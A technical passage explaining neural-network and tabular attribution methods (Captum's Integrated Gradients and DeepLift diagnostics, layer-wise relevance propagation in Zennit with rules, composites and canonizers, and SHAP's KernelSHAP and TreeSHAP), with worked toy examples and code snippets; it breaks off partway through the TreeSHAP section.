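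The methods differ greatly in how much compute they need. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists the compute for Integrated Gradients as the number of steps times the number of examples. The table below gives the same count for the other methods, using a 224 by 224 pixel image as the example. Ablation and Shapley sampling divide the image into 196 square patches, and the occlusion window is 16 pixels wide and moves 8 pixels at a time.

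| Method | Examples run per explained input | For the image | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Steps | 50 | Yes |
| Feature ablation | Groups + 1 | 197 | No |
| Occlusion | Window positions + 1 | 730 | No |
| Shapley sampling, 25 orders | Orders × groups + 1 | 4,901 | No |
| NoiseTunnel around Integrated Gradients, 10 copies | Copies × steps | 500 | Yes |

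Without patches, feature ablation would treat each of the image's 150,528 colour values as a separate feature. Captum runs perturbations one at a time by default, so raising `perturbations_per_eval` can save a lot of time if there is enough memory. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues ablated several features per batch on VGG19, going from one GPU to eight cut the time from 140 seconds to 22.

### NoiseTunnel

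NoiseTunnel wraps another attribution method, runs it on several noisy copies of the input and combines the results. SmoothGrad returns the mean of the results, SmoothGrad Squared returns the mean of their squares, and VarGrad returns their variance. The last two discard the signs, so completeness no longer applies to their scores.

Noise can also change which neurons are on. The README example applies SmoothGrad to the toy network with four noisy copies of each input and a noise standard deviation of 0.02. In row 2, $x_3$ exceeds $x_1$ by 0.18, far more than the noise, and the zero score stays at zero. In row 1, $x_1$ exceeds $x_3$ by only 0.04, and the score of $x_1$ moves from −0.592 to −0.457. If $h_2$ switched on in one of the four copies, $x_1$ would score zero there and the mean would shrink by about a quarter, to −0.44, which is close to the printed value. The smoothed score mixes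 two states of the network. That may be what the user wants near the point where $h_2$ switches on, but four copies are too few to estimate the mixture well.

### When the convergence delta is large

A convergence delta should be judged relative to $f(x) - f(x')$, so 0.1 is negligible if the output changed by 50 but serious if it changed by 0.2. For Integrated Gradients, the first step is to raise `n_steps`. If the delta shrinks, the integral was approximated with too few steps. If it stays the same, the problem is elsewhere, and a common cause is a model left in training mode.

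In training mode, a batch normalization layer rescales values using the mean and variance of the current batch. With Integrated Gradients, that batch contains the points on every image's line from baseline to input, so an image's scores depend on the other images and on `internal_batch_size`. Captum computes the convergence delta from separate runs on the inputs and the baselines, whose statistics differ again. Each run also updates the layer's stored statistics, which changes the model. Calling `model.eval()` first prevents these problems by making the layer use its stored statistics without updating them. To check, the user can attribute one image alone and then as part of a batch, and the scores should agree up to rounding.

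NVIDIA's cuDNN library can't run the backward pass of recurrent networks in evaluation mode, so users running these networks on a GPU may switch them back to training mode. Captum's *FAQ* recommends turning cuDNN off instead.

DeepLift has no steps to increase, so a large delta usually points to an operation for which it has no rule. tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* works through such a case. tangermeme is a Python package for DNA models with its own version of DeepLiftShap, which averages DeepLift scores over several baselines. The test model predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA, and a custom layer multiplies its logits by their softmax probabilities. Neither tangermeme nor Captum had a rule for that layer, so both treated it as linear. The deltas ranged from 0.66 to 1.40. Both libraries returned the same wrong scores, but only tangermeme printed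 a warning.

The plots looked plausible, which makes this kind of error dangerous. For a strong binding site, the faulty scores highlighted the right letters of the DNA sequence but overstated their importance. For a weaker site, they highlighted a pattern that disappeared once the custom layer had a rule. Adding that rule in Captum meant editing an internal dictionary. Captum's current source has a rule for multiplying two varying quantities, so this model may now work.

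tangermeme's documentation also helps to separate missing rules from rounding. Deltas regularly above 0.01 suggested a missing rule, while rounding errors were around one ten-millionth on a CPU and up to one ten-thousandth on a GPU. Rerunning a few inputs in double precision shrinks a rounding error to almost nothing and leaves a missing rule's delta as it was. The delta is no use with `custom_attribution_func`, however, because Captum applies the user's function before computing it. In the same tests, correct scores came with deltas between −2.3 and −3.8 for this reason.

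According to Captum's FAQ, DeepLift needs activations to be modules, not function calls. Captum's current source handles many function calls, including ReLU, softmax and max-pooling, but older releases may not. DeepLift also needs a separate module for each activation, because it stores the activation's input and output on the module and deletes them after use. Using the same ReLU module twice in a network raises an error, so the user has to define a second one. Layer methods generally return scores for a reused module's last use, with no error. Integrated Gradients on the model's inputs works with reused modules.

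### Errors that leave the delta small

The convergence delta can't detect a badly chosen baseline. In row 2 of the toy network, moving the baseline from all zeros to all 0.5 changes the scores from (0, −0.22, −5.20) to (0, 1.28, −2.20). Completeness still holds, but $x_2$ now has a positive score. The model outputs −3.5 at this baseline, compared with 1 at zeros, so the baseline already accounts for most of the output the user wanted to explain. Users can catch this problem by running the model on the baseline alone. Even a baseline with a neutral output can hide features. With a black baseline, for example, the black pixels of a black cat all score zero.

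A wrong target index is just as hard to notice. With `target=1` instead of 0, row 2 gets scores of (2.07, 0.44, 7.80), again with a delta of zero, because these are correct scores for the other output. This mistake is easy to make when a dataset numbers its classes from 1. A single integer also applies to the whole batch, so a user who wants attributions for each image's predicted class has to pass a list. Storing the value of the chosen output with each attribution makes such mistakes easier to find later.

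For perturbation methods, the user groups features with a `feature_mask`, which assigns a group number to every element of the input. If the mask splits a meaningful unit, the method tests inputs that could not exist. Suppose a table stores a customer's region as four columns, with a 1 in one of them and 0 in the rest. Ablating one column at a time produces a customer with no region, and the three columns that were already 0 get a score of 0. Grouping can change the scores considerably. In the toy network, ablating $x_1$ and $x_3$ as one group gives −5.20, while ablating them separately gives 0 and −3.82.

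Captum's feature ablation gives every element of a group the whole group's score so that the output keeps the input's shape. Summing the scores over a patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour channels would count the patch's score 768 times, so the user should take one value per group before computing totals.

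## Computing layer-wise relevance propagation with Zennit

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes an output score, usually a logit, back through the network layer by layer. The amount assigned to each neuron is its relevance. Unlike DeepLift, LRP does not need a baseline, but the user chooses a propagation rule for each layer, and different rules can give very different scores.

The simplest rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ the weight from it to neuron $j$ in the next layer, $b_j$ the bias of neuron $j$ and $R_j$ its relevance. Neuron $i$ then receives

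$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{b_j + \sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Suppose neuron $j$ has no bias, receives contributions of 3 and 1 from two inputs, and has a relevance of 8. It passes 6 to the first input and 2 to the second, so the total relevance stays at 8. This property is called conservation and is LRP's form of completeness. A bias breaks conservation because it counts in the denominator but no input receives its share.

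### The propagation rules

Most of the other rules define an input's contribution differently. In the table, a superscript plus means that negative values are set to zero, and a superscript minus means that positive values are. Each rule divides an input's contribution by the sum of contributions from all inputs to the same neuron, except where the table shows otherwise. Anders and colleagues collected the advice on layers from the literature, much of which LRP's developers wrote.

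| Rule | Contribution of input $i$ | Advised for |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $a_i w_{ij}$ | Layers near the output |
| Epsilon | $a_i w_{ij}$, with $\epsilon$ added to the size of the denominator | Dense layers, middle convolutions |
| Gamma | $a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)$ | Convolutions in lower layers |
| Z-plus | $(a_i w_{ij})^+$ | Dense layers and convolutions with positive inputs |
| Alpha-beta | Positive and negative parts, divided separately | Convolutions in lower layers |
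| Flat | 1 | The first layer, or several layers near the input |
| W-square | $w_{ij}^2$ | The first layer, if inputs have no bounds |
| Box | $x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$ | The first layer of an image network |

Anders and colleagues list the gamma rule for layers "close to the output", but the reason they give concerns lower layers. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* puts the rule in the lower layers, which fits that reason better.

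The epsilon rule reduces noise from neurons whose inputs nearly cancel. If a neuron gets 5 from one input and −4.9 from another, LRP-0 multiplies its relevance by 50 for the first and by −49 for the second. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the denominator doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the factors halve to 25 and −24.5, and half of the neuron's relevance is lost. Larger values of $\epsilon$ remove more noise but also lose more relevance. Zennit defaults to one millionth, which does little more than prevent division by zero, so users who want to filter noise have to set a larger value. Anders and colleagues give 0.01 as a common value.

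The gamma rule favours positive weights, which makes positive and negative contributions less likely to nearly cancel. As $\gamma$ grows, the rule approaches z-plus, which ignores negative contributions. The original gamma rule only worked for positive inputs, but Zennit has a generalized version that also accepts negative ones.

The alpha-beta rule keeps negative contributions but controls their weight:

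$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+} - \beta\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^-}\right) R_j$$

Each fraction sums to 1 over the inputs, so conservation requires $\alpha - \beta = 1$, the condition given in the Julia-XAI reference. The usual choices are (1, 0), which is the z-plus rule, and (2, 1). Anders and colleagues use the same minus sign in the formula but give the condition as $\alpha + \beta = 1$ and list $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ as common values. With those values, the shares would sum to 3 and relevance would triple at every layer. The values belong to a version of the formula with a plus sign. Zennit's documentation contains a similar mistake. It describes an error for values that do not sum to 1, but the library's own defaults of 2 and 1 would trigger that error. Users should pass `alpha=2, beta=1`.

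The flat rule gives every input of a neuron the same share of its relevance, regardless of weights and activations. People use it near the input to make heatmaps coarser, or to compare networks whose first-layer filters differ in size. The formula printed by Anders and colleagues also needs correcting here, because it divides by the number of neurons in the upper layer. In a dense layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the total relevance would grow tenfold. Julia-XAI divides by the number of inputs that feed each neuron, which conserves the total.

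The box rule takes the lowest and highest values each pixel can have, $l_i$ and $h_i$. These bounds must match the preprocessing. Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, normally subtracts 0.485 from the red channel and divides by 0.229, so red values run from −2.12 to 2.25 instead of 0 to 1. The green and blue channels have different bounds, and Zennit accepts separate bounds for each channel.

Deep Taylor decomposition, a later theory from the same research group, derives several of these rules by picking a reference point $\tilde a$ for each neuron and setting the contribution of input $i$ to $w_{ij}(a_i - \tilde a_i)$. A reference point of zero gives LRP-0. The nearest suitable point gives w-square if inputs can take any value, z-plus if they must be positive, and the box rule if they must stay between bounds. So most LRP rules do imply a baseline, but it is separate for each neuron and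 the user never sees it. The flat rule and alpha-beta with $\beta$ above zero don't fit this scheme.

### The toy network under different rules

Row 2 of the toy network from the previous section shows how much the rule matters. The input is about (0.689, 0.074, 0.867), the hidden neurons are $h_1 = 0$, $h_2 = 0.178$ and $h_3 = 5.065$, and the first output is

$$f = 1 - 2(0.178) - 5.065 = -4.421$$

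LRP starts with this output. With the epsilon rule in the second layer, $h_2$ receives −0.356 and $h_3$ receives −5.065. These sum to −5.421, and the bias of 1 accounts for the difference from the output.

In the first layer, $h_3$ has only positive contributions: 1.377 from $x_1$, 0.222 from $x_2$ and 3.466 from $x_3$. The epsilon rule passes its relevance to these inputs as −1.377, −0.222 and −3.466, respectively. The contributions to $h_2$ are −0.689 from $x_1$ and 0.867 from $x_3$, which nearly cancel. Dividing them by their sum of 0.178 gives shares of −3.87 and 4.87, so $x_1$ receives +1.377, exactly cancelling the −1.377 from $h_3$, and $x_3$ receives −1.733.

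The z-plus rule ignores the negative contribution of $x_1$ to $h_2$ and passes all −0.356 to $x_3$. Nothing then offsets the −1.377 that $x_1$ receives through $h_3$. The table gives the scores for these and other first-layer rules, always with the epsilon rule in the second layer:

| First-layer rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, Zennit's default | 0 | −0.222 | −5.199 | −5.421 |
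| Epsilon, 0.1 | −0.469 | −0.218 | −4.509 | −5.195 |
| Gamma, 0.25 | −0.756 | −0.222 | −4.443 | −5.421 |
| Z-plus | −1.377 | −0.222 | −3.822 | −5.421 |
| Alpha-beta, (2, 1) | −2.398 | −0.444 | −7.644 | −10.486 |
| Box, bounds 0 and 1 | −1.471 | −0.222 | −3.728 | −5.421 |
| Box, bounds −3 and 3 | −1.298 | −1.457 | −2.666 | −5.421 |
| W-square | −0.877 | −1.572 | −2.972 | −5.421 |
| Flat | −1.807 | −1.807 | −1.807 | −5.421 |

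The first row matches Integrated Gradients and DeepLift with a baseline of zeros. For a ReLU network, LRP-0 is the same as multiplying the gradient by the input, which Anders and colleagues call a poor explanation because gradients in deep networks are often noisy. The toy network is too small to show this noise, but it does show that z-plus gains stability by ignoring some real effects. Here, $x_1$ raises the output by keeping $h_2$ low, and z-plus assigns it no relevance for that. On this input, the Shapley values happen to lie exactly halfway between the epsilon and z-plus scores.

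The alpha-beta row breaks conservation even though $\alpha - \beta = 1$. All contributions to $h_3$ are positive, so there is no negative part to subtract, and the neuron passes on twice its relevance. Most neurons in a large layer have contributions of both signs, but a user who relies on the sum should check it.

The two box rows use the same input and differ only in the bounds. With bounds of −3 and 3, $x_2$ scores more than $x_1$ even though $x_2$ is close to zero, because wide bounds make the scores depend more on the weights and less on the actual pixel values. The scores still sum to −5.421, so checking the sum does not reveal that the bounds are wrong.

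If the scores must sum exactly to the output, Zennit can leave out the biases with `zero_params='bias'`. In the toy network with the epsilon rule, the scores become (0, −0.181, −4.240), which sum to −4.421. The option spreads the bias over the inputs in proportion to their scores, even though no input caused it.

### The starting relevance

Zennit lets the user choose the relevance at the output. The example code of Anders and colleagues uses a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for all others, whereas the calculation above started from the output score.

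LRP rules are linear in the relevance they receive, so starting from 1 instead of −4.421 divides every score by −4.421. With the epsilon rule in both layers, the two starting points give:

| Starting relevance | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output score, −4.421 | 0 | −0.222 | −5.199 | −5.421 |
| One-hot vector, 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 1.176 | 1.226 |

The signs are reversed, so a heatmap of the second row would show $x_3$ as strong evidence for the class, although it is the main reason for the low output. This happens whenever the chosen logit is negative, which is most likely when a user explains the true class of a misclassified image.

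For positive logits, starting from a one-hot vector keeps the signs of the relevance scores but removes their scale. Without biases, the scores sum to 1 whether an image's logit is 20 or 2, so both images count equally in an average. This may suit a study of where the evidence lies, regardless of how strong it is. However, with the epsilon rule in the last layer, a one-hot start divides by the logit, so a single image with a logit close to zero can dominate the average for a whole dataset.

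It is easy to convert from one scale to the other, because Zennit returns the model's output along with the relevance. For each image, the user multiplies the scores by the logit of the chosen class:

```python
start = torch.eye(1000)[targets]      # one row per image
output, relevance = attributor(images, start)
logit = (output * start).sum(1)
relevance = relevance * logit.view(-1, 1, 1, 1)
```

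Some snippets in *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, Zennit's main guide, start from a vector of ones instead, which explains all outputs at once. This is fine for demonstrating a single layer, but with a classifier it mixes the attributions for every class.

### How Zennit replaces gradients with relevance

PyTorch already has a mechanism that passes numbers backwards through a network, because it needs one to compute gradients. Zennit uses this mechanism and changes the numbers. It relies on hooks, functions that PyTorch calls at set points while a module runs. For each module with a rule, the process is:

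1. Zennit registers two hooks on the module, one that runs just before it and one that runs just after.
2. During the forward pass, the first hook sends the module's input through an identity function. The values stay the same, but the function adds a node to the graph that PyTorch uses for gradients. Zennit attaches a backward hook to this node.
3. The module computes its usual output, so the prediction doesn't change. The second hook attaches another backward hook to this output.
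4. During the backward pass, the number that arrives at the output is the relevance from the layer above. The hook on the output stores it.
5. PyTorch computes the module's ordinary gradient and passes it to the identity node. The hook there applies the propagation rule to the stored relevance and overwrites the gradient with the result.
6. The layer below receives this result as if it were a gradient, and the same steps repeat.

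At the end of the backward pass, the "gradient" of the input is the attribution. The identity node matters when one activation feeds two modules. Each module then has its own node, so each rule overwrites only the "gradient" from its own module, and PyTorch adds the two results as it would add ordinary gradients.

Most rules need very little code because a general class, `BasicHook`, carries out step 5. Zennit's *Writing Custom Rules* describes how the class runs the layer a second time, divides the relevance by the layer's output, sends the quotient back through the layer's gradient, and multiplies the result by the layer's input. For $h_3$ in the toy network, the relevance of −5.065 divided by the output of 5.065 is −1. The gradient step multiplies this by the weights (2, 3, 4), and multiplying by the inputs then gives −1.377, −0.222 and −3.466, as before. Because PyTorch supplies the gradient,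 the same code handles dense layers and convolutions.

A new rule only has to specify how to modify the input, the weights or the output in this second run. With positive inputs, the z-plus rule only has to set negative weights to zero. The built-in version makes two modified runs because a negative input times a negative weight is also a positive contribution. Such rules temporarily change the model's weights during the backward pass, so two threads shouldn't compute attributions on the same model at once.

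A layer without a rule keeps its ordinary gradient. This is correct for max-pooling, where both the gradient and the relevance should go only to the largest input, and for cropping, indexing and concatenation. For most other layers, the ordinary gradient mixes a derivative into the relevance, and the resulting heatmap may still look reasonable. Zennit's composites therefore assign activation functions the `Pass` rule, which propagates relevance unchanged. Anyone with an unusual architecture should list the model's modules and check that each has either a rule or a gradient that already propagates relevance correctly.

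### Composites

A composite assigns rules to all layers of a network at once. Zennit copies the rule for each matching layer, registers the copies, and removes them when the user leaves the `with` block. This example explains a VGG-16 image classifier with batch normalization:

```python
model = vgg16_bn(weights="DEFAULT").eval()
composite = EpsilonGammaBox(
    low=low, high=high,               # pixel bounds per channel
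    canonizers=[SequentialMergeBatchNorm()])
with Gradient(model=model, composite=composite) as attributor:
    output, relevance = attributor(images, start)
```

`EpsilonGammaBox` assigns the box rule to the first of the 13 convolutions, the gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$ to the other 12, and the epsilon rule to the three dense layers. Activations get `Pass`, and average pooling gets `Norm`, which works like the epsilon rule but for layers without weights. Max-pooling uses its ordinary gradient.

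Anders and colleagues' version of this example uses random data and an untrained network, sets the bounds to −3 and 3, and doesn't call `eval()`. With real images, users need bounds that match their preprocessing. They also need to call `eval()`, because VGG-16's dropout layers otherwise switch off random neurons.

Zennit's other ready-made LRP composites differ mainly in the rule for convolutions. An older package page, Zennit's *Attribution of Neural Networks using PyTorch*, matches four of them to presets in iNNvestigate:

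| Composite | First layer | Other convolutions | Dense layers | iNNvestigate preset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `EpsilonGammaBox` | Box | Gamma | Epsilon | None listed |
| `EpsilonPlus` | As other layers | Z-plus | Epsilon | A |
| `EpsilonPlusFlat` | Flat | Z-plus | Epsilon | AFlat |
| `EpsilonAlpha2Beta1` | As other layers | Alpha-beta | Epsilon | B |
| `EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat` | Flat | Alpha-beta | Epsilon | BFlat |

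Users can change a composite without rewriting it. They pass their own list of layer types and rules, which Zennit puts in front of the existing list, and the first match applies. `EpsilonGammaBox` with `first_map=[(Convolution, Flat())]`, for instance, uses the flat rule in place of the box rule. It still demands `low` and `high`, even though no layer then uses them. To single out one layer, a `NameMapComposite` matches modules by name. Here is the z-plus row of the toy table:

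```python
composite = NameMapComposite(name_map=[
    (['lin1'], ZPlus()),
    (['relu'], Pass()),
    (['lin2'], Epsilon()),
])
```

Anders and colleagues recommend the best-practice composites for feed-forward networks, but transformers need additional rules for attention and normalization.

### Canonizers and equivalent networks

Two networks that compute the same function can get different LRP scores. Take a function of two inputs that simply returns $x_1$, and write it as two linear layers:

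$$u_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad u_2 = x_2, \qquad y = u_1 - u_2$$

At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. The z-plus rule ignores the negative contribution of $u_2$ and passes all the relevance to $u_1$. This relevance is then split equally, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ each get a score of one half, although $x_2$ has no effect on the output. If the user multiplies the two layers into one, the weights are 1 and 0, and $x_1$ gets the full score. The epsilon rule gives the correct result in both cases, so the problem depends on the rule as well as the network.

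Canonizers reduce this dependence by temporarily rewriting the model in a standard form. The most common case is batch normalization, which in evaluation mode is a linear function. It subtracts a stored mean $\mu$, divides by a stored standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a scale $s$ and adds a shift $t$. When it follows a linear layer with weights $w$ and bias $b$, a single linear layer can replace both:

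$$w' = \frac{s}{\sigma}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{s}{\sigma}\,(b - \mu) + t$$

An example shows what is at stake. A neuron has inputs (1, 1), weights (3, 1) and no bias, so it outputs 4. Batch normalization with $\mu = 3$, $\sigma = 0.1$, $s = 1$ and $t = 0$ turns this into 10. Starting from a relevance of 10 and using the epsilon rule for the linear layer, the scores depend on how the user treats the normalization:

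| Treatment of batch normalization | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, ordinary gradient | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| `Pass` rule | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Merged into the linear layer | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The ordinary gradient multiplies the relevance by 10 because $1/\sigma$ is 10. `Pass` conserves the total but ignores the normalization. In the merged layer, the bias of −30 accounts for the gap between 40 and the output of 10. The ratio between this neuron's inputs is 3 to 1 in every case. In a real layer, each channel has its own mean and standard deviation, so the choice also changes how much each channel counts relative to the others, which changes the pattern of the heatmap.

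`SequentialMergeBatchNorm` finds the pairs to merge by looking for neighbours in the order the programmer defined the modules. If a model defines all its convolutions before all its normalization layers, the only pair it finds is the last convolution and the first normalization layer, which don't belong together. `NamedMergeBatchNorm` avoids this by letting the user name the pairs. A quick test is to run the model on one batch with and without the canonizer and check that the outputs agree up to rounding.

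Saving the model's parameters while a canonizer is active stores the merged weights. An August 2023 bug report on Zennit's GitHub *Issues* page is titled "Canonizers: BatchNorm loses bias relevance". If exact sums matter, it is best to test them on a small network first.

Residual networks such as ResNet need another kind of canonizer. Each of their blocks adds its input to the output of a few layers, usually with a plus sign in the code, but Zennit can attach rules only to modules. The gradient of a sum is 1 for each term, so without the canonizer both branches would receive the full relevance and the total would double. ResNet-50 has 16 such sums. If the layers conserved relevance, the total at the input would be $2^{16}$, or about 65,000, times the starting value.

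`ResNetCanonizer` replaces each addition in Torchvision's ResNets with a `Sum` module, to which the composites assign the `Norm` rule. A neuron that receives 3 from the shortcut and 1 from the other branch then passes three quarters of its relevance back through the shortcut. The canonizer also merges the batch normalization. For residual networks from other sources, users have to write a similar canonizer with Zennit's `AttributeCanonizer`.

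ResNet heatmaps can still be unreliable, because the two branches can nearly cancel and produce the same large factors as near-cancellation in any other layer. One GitHub user reported unstable scores on ResNet-50, and a developer replied that box bounds far below the actual range of the data cause the same instability, so it is worth checking the bounds before blaming the architecture.

Anders and colleagues cite two studies in which canonizing a network improved its attributions, both visibly and in quantitative tests. But canonizers only cover the rewrites that someone has programmed, so two equivalent networks that differ in some other way can still get different attributions.

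### LRP in Captum and iNNvestigate

Because Captum accepts a rule for each layer, a short function can do part of the work of a composite:

```python
def set_rules(model):
    for m in model.modules():
        if isinstance(m, nn.Conv2d):
            m.rule = GammaRule()
        elif isinstance(m, nn.Linear):
            m.rule = EpsilonRule()

for images, targets in loader:
    set_rules(model)        # Captum deletes the rules after each call
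    scores = LRP(model).attribute(images, target=targets)
```

This is close to `EpsilonGammaBox` but lacks the box rule for the first layer. Captum's rule for positive contributions, which a GitHub user reported as incorrect, is a poor substitute for the box rule because it only removes negative weights. With inputs (−1, 2) and weights (−2, 1), both inputs contribute 2 and should share the relevance equally, but Captum gives all of it to the second. With weights (2, 1), Captum keeps both weights, so the contributions of −2 and 2 cancel and the shares become enormous.

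Captum also computes LRP differently from Zennit, which changes one layer at a time during the backward pass. According to its source code, Captum runs the whole model forward twice. In the first run, it records the activations and changes the weights of every layer according to that layer's rule. The second run uses the changed weights. Captum then runs the backward pass and restores the original weights.

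The two libraries differ on several points that affect the scores:

| | Zennit | Captum |
|---|---|---|
| Layer without a rule | Keeps its ordinary gradient | Default rule, or an error if none exists |
| Batch normalization | Merged, if the user adds a canonizer | Epsilon rule by default |
| Residual sum | Canonizer for Torchvision's ResNets | User replaces the plus sign with a module |
| Starting relevance | User's choice, one-hot in the example | Output score |

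Captum raises an error when a layer has no rule, which is inconvenient but safer than producing a heatmap that mixes gradients and relevance. Neither Captum nor Zennit raises an error for an addition written with a plus sign, because neither treats it as a layer.

If every layer uses the epsilon rule, Captum's handling of batch normalization gives the same scores as merging, which are (30, 10) in the example above. The scores can differ if the linear layer uses the z-plus rule. For example, with weights (3, −1) and a mean of 1, the output is again 10, but $x_1$ scores 20 when the epsilon rule is applied to the normalization separately and 10 after merging. A user who compares the libraries on such a network may therefore get different scores even if neither library has a bug.

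The starting relevance also affects the scale of the scores. With identical rules, Captum's scores for each image equal those from Zennit's example multiplied by the image's logit, so dividing Captum's scores by the logit makes the two comparable.

Captum's convergence delta for LRP is the output minus the sum of the scores. According to Captum's documentation, the delta should be zero, and the epsilon rule is the cause when it isn't. Biases also make it nonzero. In the toy network, the delta would be −4.421 + 5.421 = 1, exactly the output bias, even though the calculation is correct. A large delta is therefore weaker evidence of an error for LRP than for Integrated Gradients, and it can't be reduced by adding integration steps, because LRP has none.

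One advantage of Captum is that its `LayerLRP` class returns the relevance of hidden layers. The user can pass one layer or a list of layers, or get the relevance of every layer by naming none. Users can then find the layer at which the total relevance first differs from the output score.

Someone who wants to repeat an iNNvestigate study in PyTorch can start with the Zennit composite that matches the study's preset, such as `EpsilonPlusFlat` for AFlat. The scores may still differ on networks with batch normalization or residual connections because, according to Anders and colleagues, only Zennit has canonizers. Running Zennit without its canonizers shows how much of the difference they explain.

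## Computing Shapley values for tabular models with SHAP

SHAP has a fast method for decision trees and for models that combine the outputs of many trees, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which gradient and propagation methods don't suit. It also has several methods that work on any model a user can call as a function.

For each row of a table, SHAP returns one score per column and a base value $\phi_0$, which is the model's average output. Completeness then reads

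$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i$$

The scores are Shapley values, so they depend on how the library computes $v(S)$, the output when only the columns in $S$ are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined it as the model's expected output given the known values. This requires the distribution of the unknown columns given the known ones, which users rarely have, so the paper then simplifies the problem by treating the columns as independent. The software takes a background dataset of $m$ rows, keeps the known values of $x$, fills in the other columns from each background row $b^{(k)}$, and averages the outputs:

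$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_S,\, b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of columns outside $S$. Papers call this version interventional or marginal, and the original definition conditional or observational.

A small tree shows how the two versions differ. It returns 10 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. It splits on $x_1$ first and tests $x_2$ only if $x_1$ is 1. Half of the data rows are (1, 1) and half are (0, 0). To explain the row (1, 1) with the whole dataset as background, SHAP starts from the average output, 5. If only $x_1$ is known, half of the filled-in rows are (1, 1) and half are (1, 0), so the average is still 5. The same holds if only $x_2$ is known. The first column added therefore contributes nothing and the second contributes 5, so each column scores 2.5 when averaged over both orders.

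### How SHAP selects an explainer

`shap.Explainer(model, X)` selects an algorithm automatically. In an older version of the selection code, *_explainer.py*, it first tries the explainers for linear models, trees and additive models, in that order. For any other tabular model, it normally uses the exact explainer if the background data has up to 10 columns and the permutation explainer if it has more. Newer versions may use different limits. KernelSHAP isn't among the choices, so users who want it have to call `KernelExplainer` directly.

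| Explainer | Models | Accuracy for a given background | Model runs per explained row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Any, up to about 15 columns | Exact | Up to $2^d m$ |
| Permutation | Any | Exact if columns interact only in pairs | About $2dm$ per order |
| Kernel | Any | Estimate, unless it tries every subset | $(2d + 2048)\,m$ by default |
| Tree | Tree models | Exact | None |
| Linear | Linear models | Exact | None |

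The permutation explainer adds the columns in a random order, then in the reverse of that order. In the two-column tree, the forward pass gives (0, 5) and the reverse pass gives (5, 0), so one round yields the correct average. Models with interactions among three or more columns need more rounds.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP finds the Shapley values by linear regression. For one row, it works as follows:

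1. Choose a number of subsets of the columns.
2. For each subset $S$, fill in the other columns from the background and average the outputs to get $v(S)$.
3. Give each subset a weight that depends only on its size.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts $v(S)$ from which columns are in $S$. Its coefficients are the scores.

The regression minimizes

$$\sum_{S} w(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

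With 10 columns, a subset of one column has a weight of 0.1 and a subset of five has a weight of 0.0014. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight because they show a column's effect with almost none or almost all of the other columns present. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the base value and the total to be exact. The software can build these two conditions into the regression or, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes, replace the infinite weights with a large constant such as one million.

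In the two-column tree, the conditions are $\phi_0 = 5$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 5$. Knowing either column alone leaves the output at 5, so the regression's target for each score is zero, with equal weight on both. Since the scores must sum to 5, the best fit is 2.5 for each.

LIME also fits a weighted linear model, but it sets the weights heuristically. Lundberg and Lee proved that the weights above make the regression return Shapley values, and that LIME's usual choices do not. Every model output in the regression helps estimate all $d$ scores, so KernelSHAP needs fewer model runs than a method that samples separately for each column.

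KernelExplainer is slow. For a table with 30 columns, it evaluates 2,108 subsets of the columns by default. With a background of 100 rows, that takes 210,800 model outputs for each explained row, or 2.1 billion for 10,000 rows. With up to 11 columns, the default number is enough to cover every possible subset.

`KernelExplainer` also selects features by default. Before version 0.47.0, it used a statistical criterion, and only if the run covered less than 20% of the possible subsets. The default `l1_reg` setting is now `"num_features(10)"`, which according to SHAP's documentation selects a fixed number of top features. In a table with 30 columns, at least 20 therefore score zero on every row, even if the model uses them all. The scores still sum to the right total, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the columns that were dropped. A column of moderate importance may be in the top ten for some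 rows and not for others, which distorts its average over the dataset. Setting `l1_reg="num_features(30)"` raises the limit to all 30 columns.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values from the tree's structure instead of running the model on altered rows. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) first gives a slow algorithm for computing $v(S)$. Starting at the root, the algorithm follows the row's branch at each split whose column is in $S$. At other splits, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training rows, which the tree stores. The weighted sum of the leaf values is $v(S)$.

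Repeating this for every subset takes time proportional to $TL2^d$ for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves each. The fast algorithm handles all subsets in one descent. For each column $i$ on the path to a leaf, it records two numbers:

- $z_i$, the share of training rows that continue towards the leaf at that column's split
- $o_i$, which is 1 if the explained row goes the same way and 0 if it doesn't

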